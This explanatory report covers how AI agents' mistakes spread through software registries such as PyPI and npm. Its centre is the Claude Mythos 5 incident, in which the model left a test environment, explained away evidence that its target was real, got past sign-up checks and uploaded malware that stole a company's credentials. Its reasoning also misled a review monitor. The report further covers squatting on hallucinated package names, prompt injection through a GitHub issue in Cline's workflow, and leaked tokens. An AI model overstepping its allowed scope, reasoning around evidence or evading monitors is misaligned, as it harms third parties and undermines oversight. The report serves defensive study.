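# Public Software Registries and the Spread of AI Agents' Mistakes

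## Public registries and the ways an agent acts on them

A software registry is a public service that stores named pieces of software and sends copies to any computer that requests them. Programmers depend on registries because they build most programs from components that other people wrote. Each project lists the components it needs, and an installer downloads them. npm, the registry for JavaScript, held more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases in September 2024, according to *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025). PyPI, the registry for Python, gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* on two attacks in 2026. Other registries distribute container images, AI models and agent skills. An artifact is any item that a registry distributes, and a release is one published version of an artifact.

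AI agents now publish and install software alongside people. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking its own series of actions, such as running commands, without a person approving each one. An agent with access to a publishing credential can make a release public with a single command, and machines whose owners have never dealt with the agent's operator may install it within minutes.

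In some registries, maintainers review a package before it appears. *Categorizing Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2025) lists Debian, Fedora and the R archive CRAN among them, though the review may cover only the packaging, and very few projects systematically review the source code. PyPI and npm don't require an outside reviewer to approve a package before the public can install it, although npm now runs an automated malware scan at publication (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*).

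### From upload to index

Tide-tables is a hypothetical Python package that calculates high and low water for harbor websites. Its maintainer opens a PyPI account, creates an API token, which is a long secret string that a program uses in place of a password, and saves the token in a configuration file. After that, publishing takes two commands, according to scivision.dev's *Use PyPI to distribute Python packages*. The first packs the code into an archive, and the second uploads it to PyPI, where anyone can install it.

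Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required publishers to enable two-factor authentication (2FA), a second proof of identity besides the password. Uploading with a token doesn't require the second proof, because nobody is present during an automated build to supply it. Anyone with the token can publish, including an agent on the same machine that can read the configuration file where the token is stored. PyPI's tokens are also long-lived, so a stolen one may still work months later.

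Until July 2026, anyone who found a leaked npm token that bypassed two-factor authentication could use it to create more tokens, add a maintainer and take over the account, according to *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) from GitHub, which owns npm. These tokens can still publish packages, but GitHub plans to end that around January 2027, according to its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). GitHub encourages maintainers to switch to trusted publishing, in which a named build workflow receives a short-lived credential, or staged publishing, in which a release waits in a queue until a human approves it.

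The package also needs a name. *What is a Package Manager* (Nesbitt, 2025) explains that on most registries, names form one global list and go to whoever claims them first. The maintainer of tide-tables controls that name only because nobody else had taken it. npm also supports names with an owner's prefix, such as @harbor/tide-tables, and outsiders cannot publish under that prefix.

A package's name and version number together identify a release. PyPI rejects an upload that repeats a version number, and npm never lets anyone reuse one, even after the publisher has withdrawn the release. A maintainer who finds an error in tide-tables 2.4.1 therefore cannot replace the file and has to publish 2.4.2. Until July 2026, however, a publisher could add a new file to a PyPI release that was years old, because a Python release can consist of several files, for instance one for each operating system.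 PyPI now rejects new files once a release is more than 14 days old.

After the upload, the registry adds an entry to its index, the list that installers read. The entry gives each file's name, download address, size and usually its upload time, as the Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API* specifies. It can also mark a file as "yanked", which means installers should skip it in most circumstances. Most entries include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. An installer can recompute the hash to check that it received the same file the registry holds, but a faulty release also passes this check.

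Copies then spread beyond the registry's own storage. PyPI answers index requests through a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that keep copies close to users, and it advises organizations that download heavily to consider running their own mirror or cache. *Package Manager Mirroring* (Nesbitt, 2026) distinguishes mirrors from pull-through caches. A mirror copies all or a chosen part of a registry before anyone requests it, as the tool bandersnatch does for PyPI. A pull-through cache fetches a file when someone in the organization first requests it, then keeps it for later requests. In both cases, a second copy of tide-tables 2.4.1 sits on a server that PyPI does not control. That copy can outlast the original. A bandersnatch command compares a mirror with PyPI and deletes what no longer belongs, but someone has to run it.

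### What an installation fetches

An installer rarely fetches just one package. *Dependency Resolution*, part of the manual for pip, the standard Python installer, gives the example of an imaginary package called tea, which depends on hot-water, spoon and cup. pip picks the most recent version of tea, reads its list of dependencies, picks the most recent versions of spoon and then cup, and does the same for their dependencies. If the chosen cup is incompatible with the chosen spoon, pip tries older versions of cup until it finds a compatible set, a search called dependency resolution. A project commonly has far more indirect dependencies than direct ones, and its developers chose only the direct ones.

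Package managers choose the newest version by default at nearly every step of this process. When a user names a package without a version, pip installs the latest one, and npm normally installs the one tagged "latest". npm then records a range of acceptable versions in the project's configuration file. The range follows semantic versioning, a numbering convention that npm promotes, in which developers are supposed to change the first number when a release breaks earlier behavior and the second or third when it adds features or fixes bugs without breaking anything. After installing 8.3.5, for example, npm records "^8.3.5", which accepts any version from 8.3.5 up to but not including 9.0.0. A fresh installation takes the newest release in that range. A harbor website that accepts every 2.x version of tide-tables will get 2.4.1 at its next fresh installation, though nobody at the harbor has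 changed the website's code.

The default is useful because it delivers security fixes quickly, but it delivers faulty releases just as fast. In 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package. Users downloaded those versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times over the same period, so PyPI's incident report estimated that 40 to 50% of installations were simply fetching the latest version. The estimate assumes that traffic was normal that day. It also counts downloads, and a single build server can account for many of them if it starts from an empty disk on every run.

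A project can pin a dependency to an exact version or content hash so that new releases do not arrive automatically. Developers usually do this with a lockfile, a generated file that records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, often with hashes. A hash is a stricter pin than a version number, because a file added later to an existing release matches the version number but not the hash. Commands also differ in how strictly they follow the lockfile. "npm install" uses the recorded versions if they satisfy the ranges in the project's configuration file, and otherwise resolves the dependencies again and rewrites the lockfile. "npm ci" requires the lockfile and the configuration file to agree.

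How much protection pinning gives is disputed. Lockfiles work for applications, the finished programs at the end of the chain, but a package's maintainer cannot pass one on to the projects that depend on it. If tide-tables accepts a range of versions for some calendar library, every harbor website without its own lockfile inherits that range, even if the site pins tide-tables itself. He and colleagues simulated how npm would have resolved the dependencies of a large sample of projects over 12 months. Projects with 498 or more direct and indirect dependencies made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample. For these projects, pinning only the direct dependencies did not reduce exposure to malicious updates and could increase it, which they attributed to the details of how npm resolves dependencies. Pinning dependencies inside 100 carefully chosen upstream packages cut the average spread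 of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their full set of pinned dependencies to the projects that use them, which it does not.

These results concern pins on direct dependencies and do not weaken the case for lockfiles in applications. With either kind of pinning, though, a project misses the fixes in new releases until someone updates the pinned versions, and He and colleagues cite several studies in which developers were slow to do so.

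A downloaded package does no harm until something runs its code, but that can happen before anyone uses the package. An install script is code inside a package that runs during installation, for example to compile a component for the user's machine. npm ran these scripts automatically until version 12, released in July 2026, which blocks them unless the project has approved them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists preinstall, install and postinstall scripts as the three types affected. GitHub explains that attackers had favored them because they run without waiting for a program to call the package. Installing a Python package can also run its code. pip uses wheels, which are archives that need no building, when it can, but otherwise falls back on source archives, and building one of those can run the package's code. Blocking install scripts removes the earliest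 opportunity for a faulty release to do harm, but a fault in the package's ordinary code still takes effect when a program loads it.

Container hubs, model hubs and skill directories follow much the same pattern. Docker Hub distributes container images, which bundle a program with the system files it needs. Hugging Face distributes trained AI models. Skill directories distribute skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads before a particular kind of task. Publishers upload under a name and strangers download by that name, often taking the current version. Each also has some equivalent of pinning, at least in principle. Container registries store every image under a digest, a hash of its contents, so a user can request either one exact image or a movable label such as "latest". A skill can cause damage even without a script, because an agent may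 carry out its written instructions.

### Agent mistakes and how they reach others

An agent mistake is an agent's action that causes others harm its operator did not intend, whether through error, misjudgment, misalignment or manipulation by an outsider. The operator is the person or organization that runs the agent. Misalignment means that the model's own tendencies conflict with what its developers or operator want. Manipulation includes cases where an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page. The definition excludes cases where an operator deliberately uses an agent to spread malware. It also excludes the LiteLLM attack, because human attackers intended the harm.

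This broad definition suits the people affected by a bad release. Anthropic first described the 2026 case in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI as closer to an operational failure, and later as misalignment, but the 15 systems that installed the package ran the same code either way. Their owners have to remove it, look for damage and replace any exposed passwords. The operator needs to know the cause because the fix depends on it. A misread instruction calls for a clearer one, a manipulated agent for tighter control over what it reads, and a misaligned model for another model or closer monitoring. The cause also matters somewhat to downstream owners, mainly because it helps them judge whether more bad releases are coming.

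Suppose the maintainer of tide-tables asks an agent to clear out old test files, and the agent writes a command with the wrong path that deletes the user's documents folder. If the command runs only on the maintainer's laptop, one person loses some files and restores them from a backup. If the agent also puts the command into the package's start-up code and publishes version 2.4.1, the same command deletes documents at every harbor that installs and runs the update. The maintainer has a download count but no list of those harbors, and cannot restore their files.

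An agent's actions can reach beyond the operator's machine in four ways. The most direct is publishing an artifact, which is what Mythos 5 did. Publishing requires a credential, so the operator can prevent it by withholding one, as long as the agent cannot get an account of its own.

An agent without a registry account can still do harm by writing an artifact's name into instructions that others follow, such as a README file, a tutorial or a skill. Language models sometimes produce a hallucinated name, a plausible one that nobody has registered. On a first-come registry, anyone can then register that name and control what people who follow the instructions install. The agent uploads nothing for the registry to inspect, because its mistake is in a document elsewhere.

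The third route is leaked secrets. An archive contains whatever files the build command collected, which may include passwords, access tokens or private code. The leak often harms the operator or a customer first, but an attacker who obtains a publishing token can also harm everyone who installs that publisher's packages. Deleting the release does not remove copies already on mirrors and laptops, so the owner has to cancel the secret.

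Finally, an agent can add a bad dependency to something that others install. The dependency might be abandoned, vulnerable, malicious or the wrong package with a similar name. An installer installs the dependency automatically on every downstream system that accepts the new release, whereas a mistaken name in a tutorial has no effect until a reader acts on it. The agent doesn't need publishing rights either. It can propose the change to a project, and a human maintainer who overlooks the added line will publish it under their own name.

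## The Claude Mythos 5 package on PyPI

The best-documented case of an agent publishing a harmful artifact began in 2026, when Anthropic was testing how well its model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player has to find a piece of secret text, the "flag", on another machine. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environment. The model had its usual safety training but ran without the extra safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released models, which is normal for such tests.

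The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines in the exercise could in fact reach the internet, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

### From the exercise to the upload

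Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) divides the run into 1,881 numbered actions. At about action 30, Mythos 5 used credentials it had found inside the exercise to reach the real internet. It also found what appeared to be a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers. One step was to install a Python package from PyPI, but no package of that name existed.

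Between actions 60 and 69, the model decided to register the missing package name, fill the package with malicious code and wait for the fictional company to install it. Anthropic doesn't know whether the designers of the exercise intended this solution, but finds it plausible that they did. The plan would have harmed nobody in a sealed test, but on the real PyPI anyone could register the unclaimed name and anyone could install the package.

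The model came close to recognizing that it was dealing with the real PyPI. At action 81 it noted that PyPI's defenses against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet, and at the next action it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognize the organizations that had certified the websites' identities, although they were genuine, and because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that someone had staged them.

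The model then spent most of the run trying to get past PyPI's sign-up checks. It made its first upload at around action 1,400, roughly 1,300 actions after the decision. It failed many times, and at one point looked for money to pay for a service it thought it needed, but it eventually got an account. The checks probably delayed it for hours, since the runs that Anthropic investigated took between 10 and 34 hours each. That delay would have been useful if somebody had been watching, but nobody was. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incident.

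The model published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company. The hidden code sent the company's access credentials back to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour (Anthropic first reported roughly an hour, then 90 minutes, before correcting the figure on September 10). The model started preparing a second malicious package at about action 1,685 and was still working on it when the session ran out of time.

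OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its old test runs on July 23. Anthropic found the PyPI incident and two similar ones the next day, and told the affected organizations on July 27. By July 30 it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic has not named the package, and according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628*, it has not given the date either. Outsiders think the package was mlflow-ui, whose name imitates that of the well-known MLflow project. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, lists three versions of mlflow-ui from July 18 and includes one contributor's note attributing them to Anthropic's agent. In *Edition 14* of a newsletter, the journalist Hakan (2026) checked this identification against public records. The records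 showed 19 downloads that day through the installer pip, and PyPI had quarantined the project (blocked it pending review) within 18 minutes.

These details fit Anthropic's account well, but neither Anthropic nor PyPI appears to have confirmed the name. If the name is right, the package was available to install for much less than an hour.

It is also unclear who caught the package. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems, while the Austrian newspaper report *KI außer Kontrolle* (Heute, 2026) credits a security expert in Vienna who spotted the malware and warned of it. Both could be true if the expert's warning set off an automatic block. The times for mlflow-ui would allow that, since OSV's entry is dated about 16 minutes after the project was created, shortly before the quarantine. PyPI does not seem to have published its own account.

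### Why scanners installed it first

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that deliberately install new packages to look for malware. Some malicious behavior shows up only when a package runs, so the vendors run packages in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever the code does. PyPI relies partly on such outside researchers to scan uploads and report what they find.

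Hardly anyone else had a reason to install this package. No existing project listed it as a dependency, so no automatic update could deliver it, and the employees whose instructions mentioned it were fictional. Few people install a package on its first day unless someone has told them about it, but the scanners look at new packages because they are new.

A scanner's sandbox should contain nothing worth stealing. Anthropic believes the scanner at the company that lost its credentials treated PyPI packages as safe to install. Anthropic has not named the company, but Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic Incident* that it was not the security vendor StepSecurity and that Anthropic confirmed this in writing.

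An agent that put the same code into an update of a popular PyPI package could reach far more than 15 systems, much as the LiteLLM attackers did.

### The July diagnosis and the tests of it

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, with the main fault in how people had set up the tests. The model had been told that it was offline, and a capture-the-flag challenge is an instruction to attack something. Designers of such tests often add realistic details, so a target that looks real may not be. The models had pursued only the task they were given. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured by one of the other incidents, in which an unreleased research model, the newest of the three involved, stopped when it identified its target as real. Even so, Anthropic conceded that the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone fell short of "ideal behavior".

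Most of this depends on the model having really believed it was in a simulation. The evidence for that was its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out between actions. A chain of thought doesn't always reflect everything that influences the model, so Anthropic's researchers ran a series of experiments on the record of the run.

The researchers first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs real. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real in the remaining 27%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and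 nobody asked the model during the run, but it does show that the model could recognize signs of a real system.

The researchers then paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the upload, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero around the time of publication, even though evidence that the effects might be real had been growing. The model admitted possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not see. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

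Further experiments tested the model's behavior instead of its answers. The researchers edited the record just before a decision and let the model continue from there many times. In some replays they added stronger signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details. At action 67, when the model was about to commit to the upload, the added evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence. The pattern was the same at an earlier decision point, where the model took such actions more often.

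The only change that made a difference was an inserted line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, uploads by the original route dropped to 0%, though in 22% of these replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. This result partly supports the July diagnosis, since the model avoided a target that it could not explain away as fake. But the model went ahead unless it had something close to proof that the host was real, whereas a careful person would first have required proof that it was fake.

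The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. That fell to 55% with one turn of its own activity in between, and to 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. In July, Anthropic had thought it likely that a clear statement of scope in the original instructions would have kept the model off the internet. The replays make that less certain because the reminders became less effective so quickly, though every replay began when the model was already well on its way to a harmful step. An operator who gives an agent publishing rights should not rely on a rule stated once, hours before the agent reaches the upload command.

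Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, one tool's output suggested that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Finally, the researchers built new simulated exercises in which a model could reach the flag only by going outside the permitted systems. They wanted to see how often different models would do something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system.

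| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Several older models did better than the two newest in the test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic emphasizes how much those two improved on Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the figures don't show steady progress. The rates also can't be used to predict behavior in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake.

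### The September diagnosis

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the incidents involved two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that its July claims about what the model believed were too strong, because they were based only on what the model said. The research model had stopped its attack, which Anthropic had seen as a reason for optimism, but this may have been luck. When researchers replayed the point at which it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

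Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training and found no single cause, but it did find a decision that it now regards as a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and there was some weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks scored a median of 2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model.

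The biased reasoning also made a monitor less effective. When Anthropic gave the record of the incident to an AI system that it uses to review agents' past activity, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A different safeguard, which checks each action before an agent in Anthropic's coding tool carries it out, would have refused 66% of the actions. In replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around these refusals, but the changes it made were fairly simple, and Anthropic thinks the safeguard would have been broadly effective.

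The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the four incidents Anthropic had found by then a problem in the evaluation supply chain, meaning the outside companies and environments that developers rely on for testing. Anthropic says none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. This is true, but it explains only how the model could reach PyPI, not why it spent some 1,300 actions getting a package onto it.

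The difference matters to anyone who runs an agent with legitimate internet access. If the open connection was the whole problem, better-sealed tests would solve it and ordinary users would have little to learn from the case. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggests that the connection was not the whole problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. However, that test was also a hacking exercise with the safeguards off, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything.

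Its own simulations of ordinary programming work are less reassuring about Mythos 5. When given tasks it could not finish inside its permitted environment, the model tried to get out in about 60% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Publishing a package is different from leaving a sandbox, but both show a habit of pushing past limits to finish a task. An agent that maintains software will run into many limits, including failing builds and refused uploads.

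Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the model, ran the test and chose the experiments. Anthropic has released a redacted transcript of the run to let others check its interpretation. It has also given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the PyPI incident yet. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, before it revised its diagnosis.

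## Wrong names, leaked files and bad dependencies

Mythos 5 took well over a thousand actions to get its package onto PyPI. An agent can affect strangers' machines with much less effort by writing a wrong package name into instructions, leaving a password in a published archive or adding a bad dependency to a project. These mistakes happen during ordinary programming work, and the people involved may not notice them for months.

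### A command for a package that did not exist

In October 2025, someone added 47 skills written by a language model to a public collection on GitHub. At least two included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift, supposedly a tool for modernizing code that uses React, a JavaScript library. npm had no package of that name. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

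In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traced the copies back to that one commit and found that the mistake had spread because people copied the collection. By January 14, 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained the command. About 100 were plain copies with the file still in its original place. One user had put it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated the skill into Japanese. None of the repositories was a well-known project. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name on npm that day, before an attacker could.

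The skills used npx, a command that downloads and runs a package from npm. npx asks for confirmation before it installs something new, but an agent can confirm by itself. Until January 14, the command could only fail. After that, it ran whatever the owner of the name had uploaded, which was an empty package.

npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day. Eriksen attributes these to mirrors and security scanners, because a new package that nobody uses normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and none afterwards. react-codeshift got between one and four on each of the next five days, and Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skills. That is plausible, although npm's counts don't show whether an agent or a person ran the command. At that rate an attacker would have collected roughly 900 downloads in a year, some of them from the same machines.

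Other invented names have drawn far more traffic. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that language models kept recommending "huggingface-cli", a slightly wrong version of a real installation command. Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Mirrors and scanners account for some of these downloads too, but many more people want Hugging Face's tools than want to modernize old React code.

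The first sign of a wrong name is an error message saying that the package doesn't exist. An agent that sees it may switch to another tool and carry on, leaving the instructions wrong for the next reader. A skill's author can prevent this by running every command in it once or looking up each name on the registry. Eriksen found react-codeshift with an automated version of this check, which searched GitHub for npx commands and tested whether the packages existed.

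Once somebody registers the name, the error disappears. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), coding models that run on a user's own computer produced 823 package names, and an automated classifier flagged 179 of them as suspicious. About half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI. The other half existed, but their descriptions and other details looked suspicious. A flag is not proof of a problem, since one of the flagged names belongs to a Mozilla project. Still, checking only whether a package exists would have let through every flagged package that was on PyPI. Eriksen recommends also checking that the expected person or organization published it.

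### How often models invent names

The most-cited measurement of how often models invent package names comes from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave 16 models thousands of programming questions and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They compared every package the models recommended with a list of the packages that existed in January 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the names on average, and open-source models 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names. The true rates may be slightly higher, because an invented name that an attacker had already registered counted as real.

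An invented name is useful to an attacker only if models keep producing it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had led to an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by asking the questions that programmers ask.

Newer commercial models are hardly better on this test. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist, compared with 3.59% for the best model in the earlier study. The main improvement was in models that anyone can download. DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 4.8%, in line with the commercial models. The questions may have been in the models' training data,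 which would make these rates too low. But the models answered without tools, and an agent that can search a registry should do better. Churilov ran the tests in April 2026, so they don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

Very small models still invent package names much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which looks up relevant information and gives it to the model before it answers, reduced the average to 11.5%.

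Few invented package names are used in attacks. Churilov identified 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, and 25 of these, or about 1%, had been registered roughly six months later. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the names to protect them, as Eriksen did. Churilov's list of the most widely shared names was public by mistake during those six months. Names on the list were no more likely to be registered than the others, but the study was large enough to detect only a large effect.

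Two other findings are more worrying for registries. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several AI companies at once. The models also kept recommending at least 23 names that had belonged to malware, even after the registries had removed it. A registry can block such names. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, but its security team told Churilov that anyone could still register 41 of the names on an earlier version of the list.

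These rates come from questions about a mixture of old and new software, and they can be far worse for new projects alone. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied "HalluSquatting", their term for an attack in which someone works out which names models will invent for a popular new project and registers them in advance. They looked mainly at GitHub repositories. A repository's address includes its owner's name, but people usually remember only the project's name, so an agent told to download it has to supply the owner's.

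The researchers asked six models for the download command of 15 projects, 100 times each. For five famous projects created before 2019, the models gave the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers. For ten projects created in 2025 that were trending on GitHub at the time of the study, they gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers. Most of the newer projects had appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models produced owner names without any data on those projects. In 27% of the answers about new projects, the owner they named did not exist, and anyone could have opened an account under that name.

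In tests, the coding agent Cursor CLI got 93.4% of the addresses right when it searched the web first and 99.1% wrong when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request, and no wording was safe with every model. Operators can keep the agent from guessing by giving it the full address.

Spira and colleagues also tested complete attacks. They registered an address that models invented for one popular project, placed test instructions there and asked six coding assistants to download the project. Depending on the assistant, the attack succeeded in 20 to 65% of trials, meaning that the assistant fetched the false copy and carried out the instructions. These figures describe a favorable case for the attacker, because five of the six models usually invented the same unregistered address for this project.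 In trials with invented skill names and general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw, the attack succeeded 40 to 100% of the time.

### Passwords in a settings file

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user before running a command it doesn't have permission to run. If the user answers "allow always", Claude Code saves the exact command in a settings file inside the project's folder so that it doesn't need to ask again. Any password or token in the command is saved too.

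Suppose the maintainer of tide-tables also publishes a JavaScript version on npm. The agent proposes an upload command that contains the npm token, and the maintainer, who has already approved a dozen commands that morning, chooses "allow always". This saves the command, including the token, to a settings file in the project's folder. npm builds its archive from the contents of that folder. Unless the maintainer has excluded the settings file or listed the files that belong in the package, npm will include the token in the next release without warning, and everyone who downloads the release will receive it.

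To see how often this happens, Lakera, an AI security company, inspected about 46,500 npm packages as their maintainers published or updated them. It found the settings file in 428 packages, just under 1%. In 30 of those packages, a total of 33 settings files contained credentials, including GitHub access tokens, npm publishing tokens and, in some form, the username, password and email address for an npm account. About one package in 1,500 therefore exposed credentials. That rate doesn't apply to npm as a whole, because many of its packages are older than Claude Code.

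Lakera reports no misuse of these credentials. The owners still have to replace them, starting with the publishing tokens, which also put other people at risk.

It is debatable whether this is an agent mistake. The agent wrote a secret into a command, but a person approved the command, and Anthropic's developers decided where to store the approval. No one intended to publish the secret, and an operator can't prevent the leak by supervising the agent more closely, because the leak comes from the approval itself.

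Most developers never open .claude/settings.local.json, and many file listings hide it because its folder's name begins with a dot. The file is still easy to detect, since its name is fixed and the command "npm pack --dry-run" lists an archive's contents before publication. Lakera recommends excluding the folder from every package, which takes one line in a configuration file. A registry could also check for the file at upload.

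### A clean package with a malicious dependency

On February 28, 2026, a commit that named Claude Opus as a co-author added the dependency @solana-launchpad/sdk to openpaw-graveyard, an npm package containing an agent that trades cryptocurrency. The dependency contained no malicious code itself, but it depended on @validate-sdk/v2, which posed as a tool for checking data and sent secrets from the user's machine to attackers. Pezo (2026) describes the case in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, written for the security company ReversingLabs, which had been detecting malicious versions of @validate-sdk/v2 since October 2025.

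The attackers had split their packages into two layers so that the campaign could survive detection. The clean packages offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and built up a history, while the malicious ones could be replaced if removed. When npm removed a malicious package on October 7, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day, then updated the clean package to depend on it. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages over seven months and attributes the campaign, which it calls PromptMink, to a North Korean group known as Famous Chollima.

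Pezo believes that the attackers wrote their documentation to appeal to coding agents. The packages came with long descriptions of how well they performed particular tasks. ReversingLabs identified two users of the packages, and both involved agents. One was the trading project, and the other was a bot that had created a cryptocurrency. The bot wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed. Pezo also writes that the packages fooled agents more successfully than people, but two cases are too few to establish that. The co-author line also doesn't prove that Claude chose the dependency, since the developer may have asked for it.

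Pezo reports that the malicious code ran inside the trading agent and gave the attackers access to its user's wallets, but gives no figure for any stolen money.

A person reviewing this commit would have seen one plausible new name and, on opening the package, ordinary code. The malicious code was in one of that package's dependencies. To find it, the reviewer would have had to look up every package the change brought in, including indirect dependencies, in a database of known malware. ReversingLabs has a commercial interest in promoting its own service for this, but its detections were already several months old at the time of the commit. An automated lookup before the commit could have stopped the addition without anyone judging the code, though it would not have helped in the first days after the attackers moved to a new name.

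### The Cline release

In two other cases, an agent's actions affected how software was published, even though the agent hadn't invented a name or chosen a dependency. The first case involved Cline, an open-source coding agent distributed through npm. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an automated workflow in which Claude read each new issue (a bug report or request from the public) and drafted a response. The workflow gave Claude far more access than this task needed, including the ability to run commands.

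The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that someone could take control of the agent through text in an issue. He reported this privately on January 1, 2026, but got no answer. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) uses public records to reconstruct what happened next. On January 28, an unknown person opened an issue whose title contained instructions for the agent. Bargury concludes that the agent followed them and that the intruder used the resulting access to steal the project's publishing tokens. Khan published the finding on February 9, and the maintainers fixed the workflow about 30 minutes later. On February 17, someone used a stolen npm token to publish Cline 2.3.0.

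The maintainers' advisory, published in OSV as *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), confirms that the token was stolen but doesn't explain how. The Hacker News (2026) also connects the release to the manipulated agent. If the reconstruction is right, the agent's mistake remained dangerous for eight days after the fix, because the fix repaired the workflow but left a stolen token valid. After an agent with access to credentials has processed hostile text, its operator should replace those credentials as well as repair the workflow.

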